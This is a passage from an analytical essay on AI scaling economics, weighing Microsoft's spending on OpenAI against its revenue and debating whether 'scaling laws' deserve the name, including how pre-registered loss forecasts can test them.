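Microsoft's board approved a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. GeekWire reports that Michael Wetter, who leads Microsoft's corporate development, testified in 2026 that the company's total spending on OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June. This includes $13 billion of investment commitments, along with data centres and the cost of hosting OpenAI's systems. Wetter put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. The Information reported more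 than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, using a broader definition of revenue that includes sales of Microsoft's own Copilot assistant.

Subtracting either revenue figure from $100 billion would exaggerate the loss. The spending runs to a later date than the revenue, and much of it bought data centres that Microsoft can use for years and for other customers. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI and a promise that OpenAI would spend $250 billion on its cloud services. But some of the revenue is rent that OpenAI pays for computers, probably in part with money from its own investors. Rent paid with investors' money shows that OpenAI can raise funds, but not that people will pay enough for its models to cover their cost.

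By 2026 Microsoft had spent over a hundred times its original investment without publicly showing that it had recovered the money. Its stake in OpenAI may still make the return excellent, but that depends on OpenAI's future earnings.

### The word "law"

Some critics think the name "scaling law" makes these investments look safer than they are. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law, rather than universal laws like gravity. Moore's law is the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. An investor who hears "law" may expect more certainty than a fitted line can provide, especially when the line is extended far beyond the data.

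Defenders can reply that science has many laws of this modest kind. Under Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law fails when the force is too great, but engineers rely on it within its range. Researchers have also tested the scaling laws over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain them. This reply is convincing for loss, but the reliability of the loss curve does not support a claim about profits, because no comparable law for profits exists.

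A different criticism is that belief in the scaling law helps make it come true. Lu describes Moore's law as a "coordination device" for the chip industry. Companies expected the doublings to continue and invested to keep up, which helped the doublings continue. Lu thinks expectations about scaling organise AI research in a similar way. They also attract funding, because investors who expect larger models to succeed pay for them. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times its revenue for the period. Smooth yearly progress may therefore partly reflect a steady supply of money, and progress could stop if investors changed their minds.

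Belief has much less influence on the relation between loss and compute. Investors can pay for a run of 10^26 operations, but their confidence does not affect the loss the run reaches. Researchers can change the loss if they keep adjusting a disappointing run until it meets the line, as the Baidu team did with some of its models and OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5. Registering a forecast and fixing the recipe before training removes most of that freedom. Marin's results show that the curve can pass such a test, but no developer has published a similar forecast of what a model would earn.
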